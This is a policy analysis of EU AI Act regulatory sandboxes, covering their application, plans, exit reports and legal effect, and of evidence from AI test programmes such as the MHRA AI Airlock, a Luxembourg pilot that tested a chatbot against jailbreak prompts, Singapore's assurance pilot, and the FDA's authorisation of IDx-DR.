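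Programmers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching other files or the network. This limits the damage a faulty program can do but has no legal effect. A company can take part in a regulatory sandbox while its model runs on its ordinary servers, though some projects need both kinds. Article 59 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, lets participants in a regulatory sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, provided that the project serves one of a few public interests, such as health or transport safety, and that they keep the data in an isolated processing environment.

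### Applying with a recruitment tool

Suppose a company of 30 people has trained a neural network to rank CVs for warehouse jobs and wants to sell it to employers. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software among high-risk uses of AI, so the tool will need a conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply. The company considers trying the tool in a sandbox first.

The main rules are in Article 57 of the AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces as amended in 2026. Article 58 leaves much of the procedure to an implementing act, a detailed regulation that the European Commission adopts under powers the Act gives it. The Commission's services circulated a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The draft is the best guide to the procedure, but it predates the 2026 amendment and its details may change.

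Under the draft, the company can apply if its tool is not yet on the market or in service, or if the tool is about to undergo a substantial modification. It may apply with an employer, and will need one to test the tool on real applicants. The authority must consider why the company needs the sandbox, what regulators could learn, whether the project serves the public interest, how mature and economically viable the project is, and how innovative the system is.

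The list does not include how much harm the system could do. An authority could therefore turn away a risky recruitment tool because it was unoriginal, and the company could still do its own assessment and sell the tool. Sandboxes are voluntary, so an authority can test the most dangerous systems in one only if their makers apply.

The authority must answer within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. Small firms take part free, apart from any exceptional costs, and the draft gives them priority. Larger companies may have to pay a fee.

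Once the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan. The Act defines this as a document covering the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. The draft adds an end date, a list of the legal duties under examination, whether the project uses personal data and, if the risks warrant it, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The two sides can change the plan during the project if both agree.

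Neither the Act's definition nor the draft's list includes a pass mark. A careful authority would include in the plan the thresholds that Article 9 will require. Otherwise the company could look at the results first and then choose thresholds that its tool had met.

The plan also has to specify how much access the authority will have. Article 57 tells the authority to supervise but gives it no specific right to the model's weights, and the draft only lets it request additional information where necessary. Officials might therefore get white-box access in one project and little more than documents and the company's own test results in another.

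### Legal guidance and technical testing

An official can answer some of the questions in a sandbox project by reading the law and a description of the product, without running the model. For example, the company may want to know who counts as the provider if an employer retrains the tool on its own staff records, or what employers must tell job applicants.

Whether the tool treats applicants fairly is a technical question that takes data to answer. The company could submit 2,000 old CVs twice, adding a one-year career break the second time but leaving total experience unchanged. Say the tool shortlists 600 of the original CVs, and 150 of those drop off the list once the break is added. Women take more career breaks to look after children than men do, so the company may have a discrimination problem. It retrains the tool on more careers with breaks and repeats the test, and only 20 drop off.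 The test requires only black-box access, and another assessor can check the result.

Article 57 requires the authority to give guidance on the law's requirements, but not to run any tests. The sandbox must provide an environment in which participants can test, but how much testing takes place depends on the plan. Article 58 calls for sandboxes to help develop tools for measuring and explaining qualities such as accuracy and robustness. It also calls for them to involve outside laboratories and testing facilities, which could make up for a lack of engineers at the authority. Still, a company could complete a project consisting entirely of legal advice.

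A sandbox project that only settles a company's legal questions may save it months of work, but it provides no evidence about how the tool behaves, so it does not support the argument that testing can replace some inspection. An assessor can therefore infer very little from the word "sandbox" without knowing which tests took place.

### A trial with real applicants

Testing the tool on old CVs shows how it ranks people, but the company needs a trial at a real employer to find out how recruiters will use its rankings. Article 57 allows such trials in a sandbox under the authority's supervision, and Article 58 requires the authority and the company to agree on safeguards for people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

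The sandbox plan must include the real-world testing plan described in Article 60 where that applies. (The 2026 amendment added a reference to a new Article 60a.) In its 2024 text, Article 60 governs trials of high-risk systems outside sandboxes. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A trial may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified staff must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

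In the safest trial of the recruitment tool, recruiters would rank all the applicants and make their decisions before seeing the tool's ranking. No applicant would lose a job because of the tool, and the company could count how often the two rankings differ. But the trial would not show whether recruiters defer to a bad ranking. To test that, recruiters have to see the tool's rankings while they decide, and someone has to review the rejections quickly enough to reverse them before the job is filled.

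Under Article 60, a company planning a trial outside a sandbox may treat it as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. Germany's bill to implement the Act, which the cabinet adopted in February 2026, keeps that rule, according to *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) by the industry association KI Bundesverband. Inside a sandbox, a company should not be able to treat a missing reply as approval, because the authority has to agree to the plan and its safeguards. This may be the most useful difference for the public between the two kinds of trial.

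If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must adequately reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The draft also allows suspension when the company breaks the terms of the plan, or asks to stop and gives reasons.

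### What the exit report must contain

When the project ends, the company can ask for written proof of the activities it carried out successfully. The authority must also provide an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Under the draft, it has two months to do so.

The draft's minimum contents are mostly legal. The written proof must state the types of activity, the legal requirements that the project evaluated, and whether the company completed the project. The exit report must add the main regulatory issues and how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. An authority could meet all of these requirements without stating how many CVs the company tested, how often the tool failed or which version of the model was examined. Article 57 requires "results", so a good report would include these details, but the draft doesn't specify them.

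A report that left out the model's version would have a serious gap. If the company retrained its tool a month after leaving the sandbox, the report would describe a model the company no longer sells, and a reader might have no way to tell.

Outsiders may also see a favourable selection of reports, because an authority can publish an exit report only if the company agrees. The Commission also needs the company's agreement to read it. The draft would let authorities publish key findings that are not confidential. It would also require the sandbox authority to give further information about a system, on request, to market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. A regulator investigating the recruitment tool could therefore learn more than the company chose to show, but a rejected applicant could not.

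### What the report is worth in law

Under Article 57, the company may use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

This gives the documents some weight as evidence but doesn't make them an approval. The draft states that neither has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, and its recitals add that leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity and gives no permission to sell. These statements aren't binding while the regulation is a draft, but the Act itself supports the same conclusion. It expressly grants a presumption of conformity to systems that follow harmonised standards, while Article 57 contains no such grant for sandbox participants.

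| Document | Who issues it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | The sandbox authority, on request | Evidence of activities carried out successfully |
| Exit report | The sandbox authority | Evidence of activities, results and lessons |
| Declaration of conformity | The provider | The provider takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements |
| Certificate | A notified body | Third-party approval, where the Act requires it |

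A presumption would help the company much more. If the company followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, an authority that doubted the tool would have to show what was wrong with it. With only an exit report, the company still has to prove its case, with the report as part of its evidence. Few companies can rely on a presumption yet. In October 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service counted one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

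A sensible reading of "positively" is that an assessor should not make the company repeat work that the report documents properly. The word is awkward because a report may include failed tests, and it can hardly mean that a notified body must count those in the company's favour. If the first reading is right, a report with the 2,000 CVs, the method and the error counts could save a good deal of time, whereas a report on legal advice would leave all the technical testing to do.

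Like credit scoring, the recruitment tool goes through internal control, so no notified body will assess it before sale. The company will use the exit report in its own assessment, which it could have completed without the report. The first outside official to weigh the report may be a market surveillance inspector, perhaps years later and after a complaint. The report will probably make more difference for biometric systems that need a notified body, because an independent assessor reads it before the product is sold.

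### Fines and damages

Fines for breaching most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small firms. Authorities may not impose these fines on a sandbox participant that keeps to its plan and terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers fines under other laws only if the authority responsible for those laws actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance. A company that wants protection from fines under data protection law therefore needs the data protection authority involved from the start.

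The protection does not cover harm to other people. If the tool ranks a woman last during the trial because of a career break, and she misses out on the job as a result, she can sue for damages under the ordinary rules on liability and discrimination. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that an official approved the plan. It is reasonable to spare a company a fine while it is trying to learn the rules, but still make it compensate people it harms who never asked to take part in the trial.

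The exemption from fines is also narrow in practice, because the Act doesn't apply to testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for trials in real-world conditions. A company that tests its tool on old CVs in its own office therefore risks no fine under the Act even outside a sandbox, though data protection law still applies. The sandbox's protection matters mainly when real applicants are involved or when several laws overlap.

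### How far the EU has got

Each member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a working sandbox. The Regulatory Review reported that only one of the 27 had one in May 2026, and the amending regulation moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Member states may meet the obligation jointly or by joining an existing sandbox that gives them equivalent coverage.

The implementing act has also moved slowly. The Commission consulted on its draft from 2 to 30 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and may run a sandbox for them, submitted formal comments in March. The Commission had still not adopted the act in April. That spring, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, published by Germany's network regulator,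 the Bundesnetzagentur, described the act as waiting to go before a committee of member states. There has been no public sign of adoption since. The draft would also need updating, because it still contains the old deadline and the amended Article 58 calls for additional rules on governance.

The amendment also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. It would admit systems that the Office supervises, chiefly those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. A recruitment assistant that a large AI developer built on its own language model might qualify, but the 30-person company with its own small network would have to apply to a national authority. The law firm CMS, writing about the proposal, expected the EU sandbox to operate from 2028, but the final text sets no date.

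On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced a recommendation on all regulatory sandboxes, not just those for AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the recommendation encourages member states to set clear conditions for participation, make cross-border tests easier, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also includes guidance on collecting and analysing results.

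The recommendation is not binding and doesn't change the legal effect of an exit report under the AI Act. Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's proposal for it goes beyond administrative coordination and could simplify regulation from the bottom up and help build a shared culture of innovation. That is a hope about how national authorities will behave. A Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026) records that the Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal.

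### Can a company choose the most lenient authority?

Some national authorities will have more money and engineers than others. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that providers might therefore choose less stringent sandboxes, which would make enforcement of the Act inconsistent. The draft does not require a company to use its own country's sandbox. Article 58 also requires participation to have the same legal effects across the Union, so a thin report from a lenient authority has the same formal status in every member state as a thorough one.

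Defenders can point to the common rules in the implementing act, once it exists, and to shared templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Authorities must also publish their annual reports or summaries, which may expose an authority that never finds a problem. A stronger reply is that leniency gives a company little legal advantage, because the report creates no presumption of conformity and a notified body in another country can still ask for the missing tests.

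That reply is less convincing outside the law. An employer choosing recruitment software may not know the difference between completing a sandbox and passing an inspection, and a company can truthfully advertise that it worked under a regulator's supervision. Critics of the British sandbox similarly complained that it gave products an appearance of regulatory legitimacy without addressing wider risks. Publishing the test results with the report would help, because buyers and competitors could see how much the company had tested.

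### Why would a company join?

In a sandbox, a company must show its unfinished product to a regulator, negotiate a plan and wait for a report that does not amount to approval. The company remains liable for damage throughout. Critics doubt that small firms have the legal staff to handle the process, even when it is free.

Supporters answer that guidance is most useful to those firms, since a large company can pay for its own lawyers. They also cite a study of the FCA's sandbox, which found that participants raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. This is some evidence that joining benefits firms, at least in finance. But investors may have responded as much to the FCA's selection of promising firms as to what happened in the tests, and the amount a firm raises does not show whether its product is safe.

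The EU's timetable weakens the incentive further. Suppose a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and the recruitment company applies that day. The authority may take until 2 November to decide. Even if the company then agreed a plan and finished its tests within a month, which would be very fast, the exit report might not arrive until February 2028, about two months after the high-risk rules begin to apply. A company that skips the sandbox could put its tool into service before those rules apply and benefit from the exemption for systems already in use.

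Regulators may gain more from sandboxes than companies do. They can watch systems in operation before writing guidance, and their annual reports can inform later changes to the Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* presents sandboxes as a strategic tool for learning and considers it a mistake to treat them as a way to speed up compliance. If learning is their main purpose, failed projects are as valuable as successful ones, and authorities should report on them just as fully. The draft does little to ensure this, because it ties the exit report to completing participation and doesn't say what the authority owes the public when a company withdraws halfway.

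## What have supervised test programmes found so far?

A supervised test programme can help testers find defects in a product, regulators learn where their rules are unclear, and companies raise money. Only the search for defects bears directly on whether testing can replace part of an inspection.

### A chatbot that drafts data-protection assessments

An Italian start-up built an assistant that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, in which EU law requires them to set out the risks of certain uses of personal data. Users answer questions in English, French or Italian, and a large language model helps produce the assessment. The start-up entered the assistant in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that is testing AI sandboxes before member states have to open them. EUSAIR played the part of the national authority, and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and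 Technology (LIST) supplied an outside tester.

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tester ran the assistant against StrongReject, a published set of prompts designed to make a language model ignore its restrictions, and that a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The start-up's product manager and developer then added guardrails (controls meant to stop unsafe exchanges), and the assistant resisted the attacks better in a later run. EUSAIR's legal experts assessed the remaining risk, and EUSAIR attached the test report to its exit report.

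This gives some support to the argument for testing, because nobody had to understand the model's weights to find the weakness, reduce it or check that the fix had helped. An outside organisation supplied the tester, and the start-up made the correction during the pilot, before customers began using the product.

The size of the success is unclear because Buscemi and colleagues don't report how many attacks worked in either run. The rate could have fallen from 40 per cent to 2 per cent, or only to 30. They also don't say whether the later run included prompts the developer hadn't seen, or whether the guardrails made the assistant refuse legitimate questions. The tester built a second test to compare how well different models completed assessments in different languages, but the paper gives no results for it. That test may matter more to customers, since an assistant could resist every attack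 and still leave the main risk out of an assessment.

### Who chooses the tests, and who can check them

LIST used the pilot to try out part of the Configurator, its open-source software for organising tests in a sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues derived 11 requirements for such software from Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act, consultations with authorities and their own work on the pilot. The requirements are design proposals and have no legal force.

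Five of the requirements concern flexibility and openness. Testers should be able to choose tests that suit the product, combine tools from different makers and add new ones. The software should also run on the company's own computers when data are confidential, and anyone should be able to inspect its core code. The other six concern the results. The software should store them in a common format, show each participant a suitable view, limit who can see what, generate reports, keep a record that reveals tampering, and protect everything from attackers.

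The record that reveals tampering may be the most important of these for a certifier, who needs to know that nobody changed a result between the test and the report. The Configurator's log computes a digital fingerprint of each entry and combines the fingerprints into one. Altering any entry would change the combined fingerprint, so anyone with a published copy of it could detect the alteration.

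However, the pilot produced no such log. The tester also ran both tests outside the Configurator's test engine and imported the results. The pilot therefore showed that the software can collect results and turn them into a report, but readers have to trust that the results are the original ones.

A complete and honest log of badly chosen tests can still be misleading. In the projects Buscemi and colleagues have in mind, the tester selects the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can insist on a minimum set. The provider knows the product well but has a reason to steer the tester away from tests the product might fail. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment can look favourable "through omission rather than misreporting". For example, the company with the recruitment tool could suggest several tests of accuracy and never mention career breaks.

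The Configurator lists the chosen tests in its report, but an authority can see what was left out only if the official reading it knows which tests should have been there. The software also uses a language model to draft a profile of the product, which guides the choice of tests. During development, the model sometimes put a product in the wrong sector or left out groups of people the product would affect. Users can correct the profile, but if nobody notices that a group is missing, a relevant test could be left out too.

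Buscemi and colleagues leave open who should have the final say. If the results are to support certification, the authority is the best candidate, because it needs the answer and doesn't sell the product.

### Four medical products in the AI Airlock pilot

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has published much more detailed results. Its sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, began with a pilot that ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. The pilot received 40 applications, and four companies completed it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three settings: workshops in which experts discussed a product, virtual tests, and real-world tests in places such as hospitals, where the AI's outputs did not affect decisions about patients.

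The clearest result came from SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. SmartGuideline is designed to prevent this by retrieving passages from approved guidance and basing its answers on them. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which. Evaluators found no hallucinations in 436 answers from SmartGuideline and 23 in 436 answers from ChatGPT-4o.

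An earlier version had achieved its clean record partly by not answering 35 of 413 questions, while ChatGPT-4o answered all 80 it received. After the developers added information about drugs, the later version failed to answer only 5 of 436. Some of these failures depended on wording. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when the question asked for "referral criteria". The MHRA report treats missing answers as carrying no clinical risk because they give a doctor nothing to act on. That seems to understate the risk, since a busy doctor who can't find the criteria might not refer the patient.

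The developers of OncoFlow, a tool for cancer specialists, tried to extract facts from hospital reports with hand-written rules, which people can read, and with several language models, which are opaque. The rules worked for dates and numbers but did badly on complex clinical findings, while the best language-model configuration reached about 90 per cent accuracy. This supports the view that interpretable systems are at a greater disadvantage with ordinary language than with tables of loan data. The opaque system also had a hallucination rate of 3.4 per cent and some trouble when two reports on the same patient disagreed. Of the 16 clinicians surveyed, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important".

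Philips mainly tested a way of evaluating AI. Its Auto Impression software uses a language model to write the summary of a radiology report. In the test, a second language model scored the summaries, and two radiologists checked its scores on 70 summaries. They disagreed with it in 35 of 140 judgements about accuracy and 49 of 140 about completeness. The second model also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the radiologists thought the recommendation inappropriate. Nobody assessed the clinical accuracy of Auto Impression itself, because time was short and there was too much data.

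The fourth project examined what happens to the people using a system. Newton's Tree makes FAMOS, a dashboard that tracks an AI system's inputs and outputs and how often staff agree with it. At Leeds and Glasgow, four readers per site interpreted chest X-rays with AI suggestions. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. In Leeds, three of the four readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked office hours.

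In the body of its report, the MHRA calls this an interim finding that "may suggest" automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought. In the summary, it says more firmly that the pilot identified a pattern of over-reliance. The cautious version is better supported. With four readers at a site, one person could account for much of the trend, and readers may also agree with the AI more often because they have learned when it is right.

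All these results depend heavily on the companies. The MHRA team did not review the products' technical files, some of which did not exist yet, and had no access to the test datasets. It considered this appropriate because the pilot aimed to explore problems with regulation, not to decide whether products complied. That is reasonable for research, but it means the figures in the report are not the regulator's own findings. The Luxembourg pilot published fewer numbers but had an outside tester.

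### A safeguard that did little in real use

The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 until spring 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), four of them went through only simulation workshops. The other three also went through virtual or real-world tests. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) explains that the agency advised on the methods, but the companies carried out all of these tests and analysed the results.

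One of the three was TORTUS, which transcribes medical consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical notes. The clinician must review each note before it enters the patient's record. TORTUS was already in use as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which makers can certify themselves.

The company wanted to know how often its notes went beyond record-keeping and might influence treatment. It counted a note as "drifting" if any passage lacked support in the transcript and could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. One note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. The transcript did not support this, and it could have made a doctor less likely to consider a lung disease.

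TORTUS has two safeguards. The first, the Shell, looks for unsupported statements in the draft note and removes them. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens what the clinician types into a box for extra information and is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose. The company tested both on 100 simulated consultations, each with planted text that the guardrail should catch. It then reran 580 real consultations with the safeguards on and off, without changing the notes that clinicians received. The table gives the share of notes with drift.

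| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell made a large difference in both settings. The Context Guardrail clearly helped in the simulated consultations, but in real ones the company's statistical analysis of the share of each note that drifted found no significant effect. This is probably because clinicians hardly ever tried to misuse the system. They typed something into the box in only 15 per cent of the real consultations.

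A certifier who had seen only the simulated results would have overestimated the guardrail. The simulation was still useful because it showed that the guardrail works against deliberate misuse, which could become more common. But it gave little evidence of how well the guardrail works during an ordinary day in a clinic.

The 20 per cent figure with both safeguards on seems high for a product that no outside body had to approve, though it is only a rough estimate. Another language model, GPT-5.2, classified which unsupported passages could affect a clinical decision. The radiologists in the pilot often disagreed with their AI judge, although that was a different model with a different task. Some of the passages GPT-5.2 flagged were fairly mild, such as standard advice to seek help if symptoms got worse.

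### Rules that turned out to be unclear

The AI Airlock's main purpose was to find gaps in the rules, and it found many. PANProfiler, which analyses images of bowel cancer tissue, raised the question of when a changed model needs a new assessment. Its developers compared two versions and found that the second performed better while its purpose, clinical claims and risk class stayed the same. They concluded that current law could in principle handle such an update but that the guidance is unclear about when a change counts as significant. The lender would face the same uncertainty after retraining its loan network.

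NHS England proposed a way to handle changes to its own tool, which summarises patients' hospital records at discharge. Before making a planned change, such as replacing the underlying language model, staff would check the new version against limits for hallucination and completeness. If it missed any limit, the change could not go ahead. Regulators call this a predetermined change control plan. An approved body, the UK's equivalent of a notified body, would agree the permitted changes in advance, so it wouldn't have to reassess the product each time.

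Octopath, which looks for dividing cells in images of tissue, raised a more basic problem with relying on test results. Its makers reported that it found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells really were dividing. If so, a test scored against the pathologists' count would record those correct detections as errors. The MHRA notes that the usual comparison may need rethinking when an AI system consistently detects more than human reviewers can.

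In a workshop on Numan's weight-loss assistant, participants considered when a wellness product becomes a medical device. They put a good deal of weight on disclaimers when discussing the question in the abstract, but relied much more on what the product did once they had concrete examples. Features that seemed harmless individually, such as remembering a user's symptoms and explaining blood results, looked medical in combination.

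The AI Airlock's reports can show that a rule is unclear, but they are not formal guidance, according to the MHRA's overview page, *AI Airlock*. Many of the second phase's 31 recommendations call for new guidance. While the MHRA was writing up that phase, a draft regulation appeared that would put change control plans into UK law, though the MHRA doesn't credit the AI Airlock with this in its report. The draft leaves out Class I devices and most diagnostic tests, so it would not cover PANProfiler, or TORTUS as currently classified.

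An outside evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were very satisfied with how the programme ran, but their most consistent request was for clearer guidance that would apply beyond individual products. The technical experts thought the tests needed 6 to 12 months, but the whole engagement with companies had lasted 6.

### Singapore's tests of products already in use

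Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, tested generative AI applications that organisations had already deployed. It paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation, which belongs to the government agency responsible for the digital economy, wanted to test complete applications because most existing work examined only the general-purpose models underneath them.

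One lesson was that the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A hospital can tolerate fewer mistakes from a clinical tool than a shop can from a customer-service chatbot. Connecting a model to an organisation's data and systems also creates more places where something can go wrong. A certifier therefore needs to test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers also concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. They said this might change as the technology improved. The radiologists' disagreements with Philips's AI judge also suggest that human experts are needed, as does the MHRA's finding that an AI judge was not enough by itself for the NHS discharge tool.

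The pilot led to draft voluntary guidelines for testing for four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The pilot's lessons are about how to test, and they don't show how often the 17 applications failed or whether testing before release would have caught the failures.

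### A decade of fintech sandboxes

The evidence that sandboxes help companies raise money comes mainly from finance. Supporters often cite a study of the FCA's sandbox by economists from the Bank for International Settlements, who measured firms' funding, survival and patents. None of these is a measure of safety, and the economists warned that their results do not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall.

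In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2025), the law professor Hilary Allen argues that ten years of experience with sandboxes give little support for extending them to AI. The UK and Norway have already done so, with sandboxes focused on privacy law. Allen objects most strongly to relaxing rules that protect the public in the hope that innovation will make up for the lost protection. She also doubts that regulators learn as much as they expect. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators see few that already comply with every rule and few that deny the rules apply to them. A regulator that has picked a firm and gets most of its information from that firm may also begin to share the firm's outlook and want it to succeed.

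Allen cites Doug Sarro's study of Canada's sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms, which found that regulators kept using sandbox arrangements to oversee platforms long after the platforms had officially left. Sarro also found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after it had seriously harmed consumers. Allen also cites a 2019 report, produced with the office of a United Nations special advocate, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox trials without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

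Defenders reply that sandboxes protect consumers by letting people find and reduce risks before a product spreads. Allen quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who makes this case for AI and adds that sandboxes can adapt to new technology much faster than legislation. In a 2017 review of its sandbox, the FCA reported that it had worked with firms to build safeguards into their products. That review is weak evidence because the FCA was judging its own programme. The Luxembourg pilot gives Ringe's argument some independent support, since an outside tester found a weakness and the start-up reduced it.

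Allen's objection to relaxed rules applies less to the AI programmes, because the EU's sandboxes have no general power to waive the AI Act and the AI Airlock's real-world tests kept the AI's outputs out of decisions about patients. Her point about selection is harder to answer. For its pilot, the MHRA favoured companies that already had data and a place to test, and the outside evaluators found that the chosen companies were well prepared for the regulatory problems. Less careful developers, whom a certifier most needs to catch, might have produced worse results.

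The finding that most questions don't need a live test is probably right about legal questions, such as whether Numan's assistant was a medical device. But it took a live test to measure how little difference the Context Guardrail made in 580 real consultations.

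## Which opaque systems have been approved mainly on test evidence?

The AI Airlock and the Luxembourg pilot produced reports but no approvals. Authorities have let some opaque systems onto the market, though, and the best-documented case is American medical software that screens for eye disease.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of American diabetes patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets the staff of an ordinary doctor's practice do the screening. An assistant photographs each eye twice, and the software reports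 that the patient has more than mild retinopathy, that it found none, or that the pictures are too poor to tell. No doctor has to look at the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After each test, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera, along with a scan that shows swelling in the retina. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the images without seeing the software's result.

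Both methods gave a usable result for 819 people. Of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR found 173, and it correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it catches) was 87.2 per cent and its specificity (the share of people without the disease it clears) was 90.7 per cent. The researchers had discussed targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent with the FDA in advance.

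The true sensitivity could be below the 85 per cent target, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The researchers formally tested whether they could rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent, and they could. In the terms used earlier for audits, they presumed non-compliance, but set a lower bar than the target suggests.

IDx paid for the trial and its founder led it, so independence was a serious concern. The researchers dealt with it better than most of the programmes in the previous section did. They froze the software before the trial began, and an outside firm held the software, images and results and denied IDx access to them until the data were final. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case for 40 people whom the Wisconsin centre could not fully grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7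 per cent.

Sensitivity was much lower in real practices than in the laboratory, where an almost identical version of the system had reached 97 per cent on a set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices, and a less selective group of patients.

### What the FDA had besides the trial

The FDA considered much other evidence, according to its decision summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces. IDx gave the agency a full description of its algorithms and an analysis of possible failures, their severity and how they would be prevented. It also tested the software's parts separately and together, and documented the software's defences against hacking. In a repeatability study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software produced the same result every time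 for 23 of them, and for the other, one result in ten differed.

The FDA also limited the authorisation to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to a single model of camera. IDx had to train operators and agree a protocol stating which software changes would need a new submission.

IDx-DR is also less of a black box than the loan network. It has separate detectors for typical signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another trained algorithm that combines their outputs. Most of the detectors are opaque neural networks, but each has a stated job, unlike the loan network's units, so an engineer can check a haemorrhage detector against pictures of haemorrhages. The FDA noted in its summary that the design analyses disease features that matter to a retina specialist. IDx-DR is therefore a weaker precedent for approving a single large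 network that nobody has divided into parts.

Finally, the FDA considered what happens when the software is wrong. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye examination that doctors recommend every year anyway. A missed case delays treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the next screening may catch it. Relying on the next screening is somewhat optimistic, because the case for IDx-DR is that many patients don't turn up for regular examinations.

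The FDA relied mainly on testing to decide whether IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy. The other evidence covered questions that a trial of 900 people could not settle, such as rare software faults, cyberattacks and future versions.

Few medical AI products have had a trial this thorough before sale. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200, most of them through a route that requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. IDx-DR's authorisation opened that route to competing products. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists another retinopathy detector, AEYE-DS, as cleared this way in November 2022.

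Even for a narrow task like this, the measured error rate depends on how an error is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with three retinal specialists. On the same patients' images, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91 per cent under one grading scale and 68 per cent under another.

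### Breast screening: on sale first, tested later

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores mammograms for cancer risk. It already had the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU, when Swedish researchers began testing it in April 2021 in MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. Most of the published evidence at that point came from running such software on stored images.

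The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the Transpara software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the decision, so the trial tested radiologists using the software, not the software alone.

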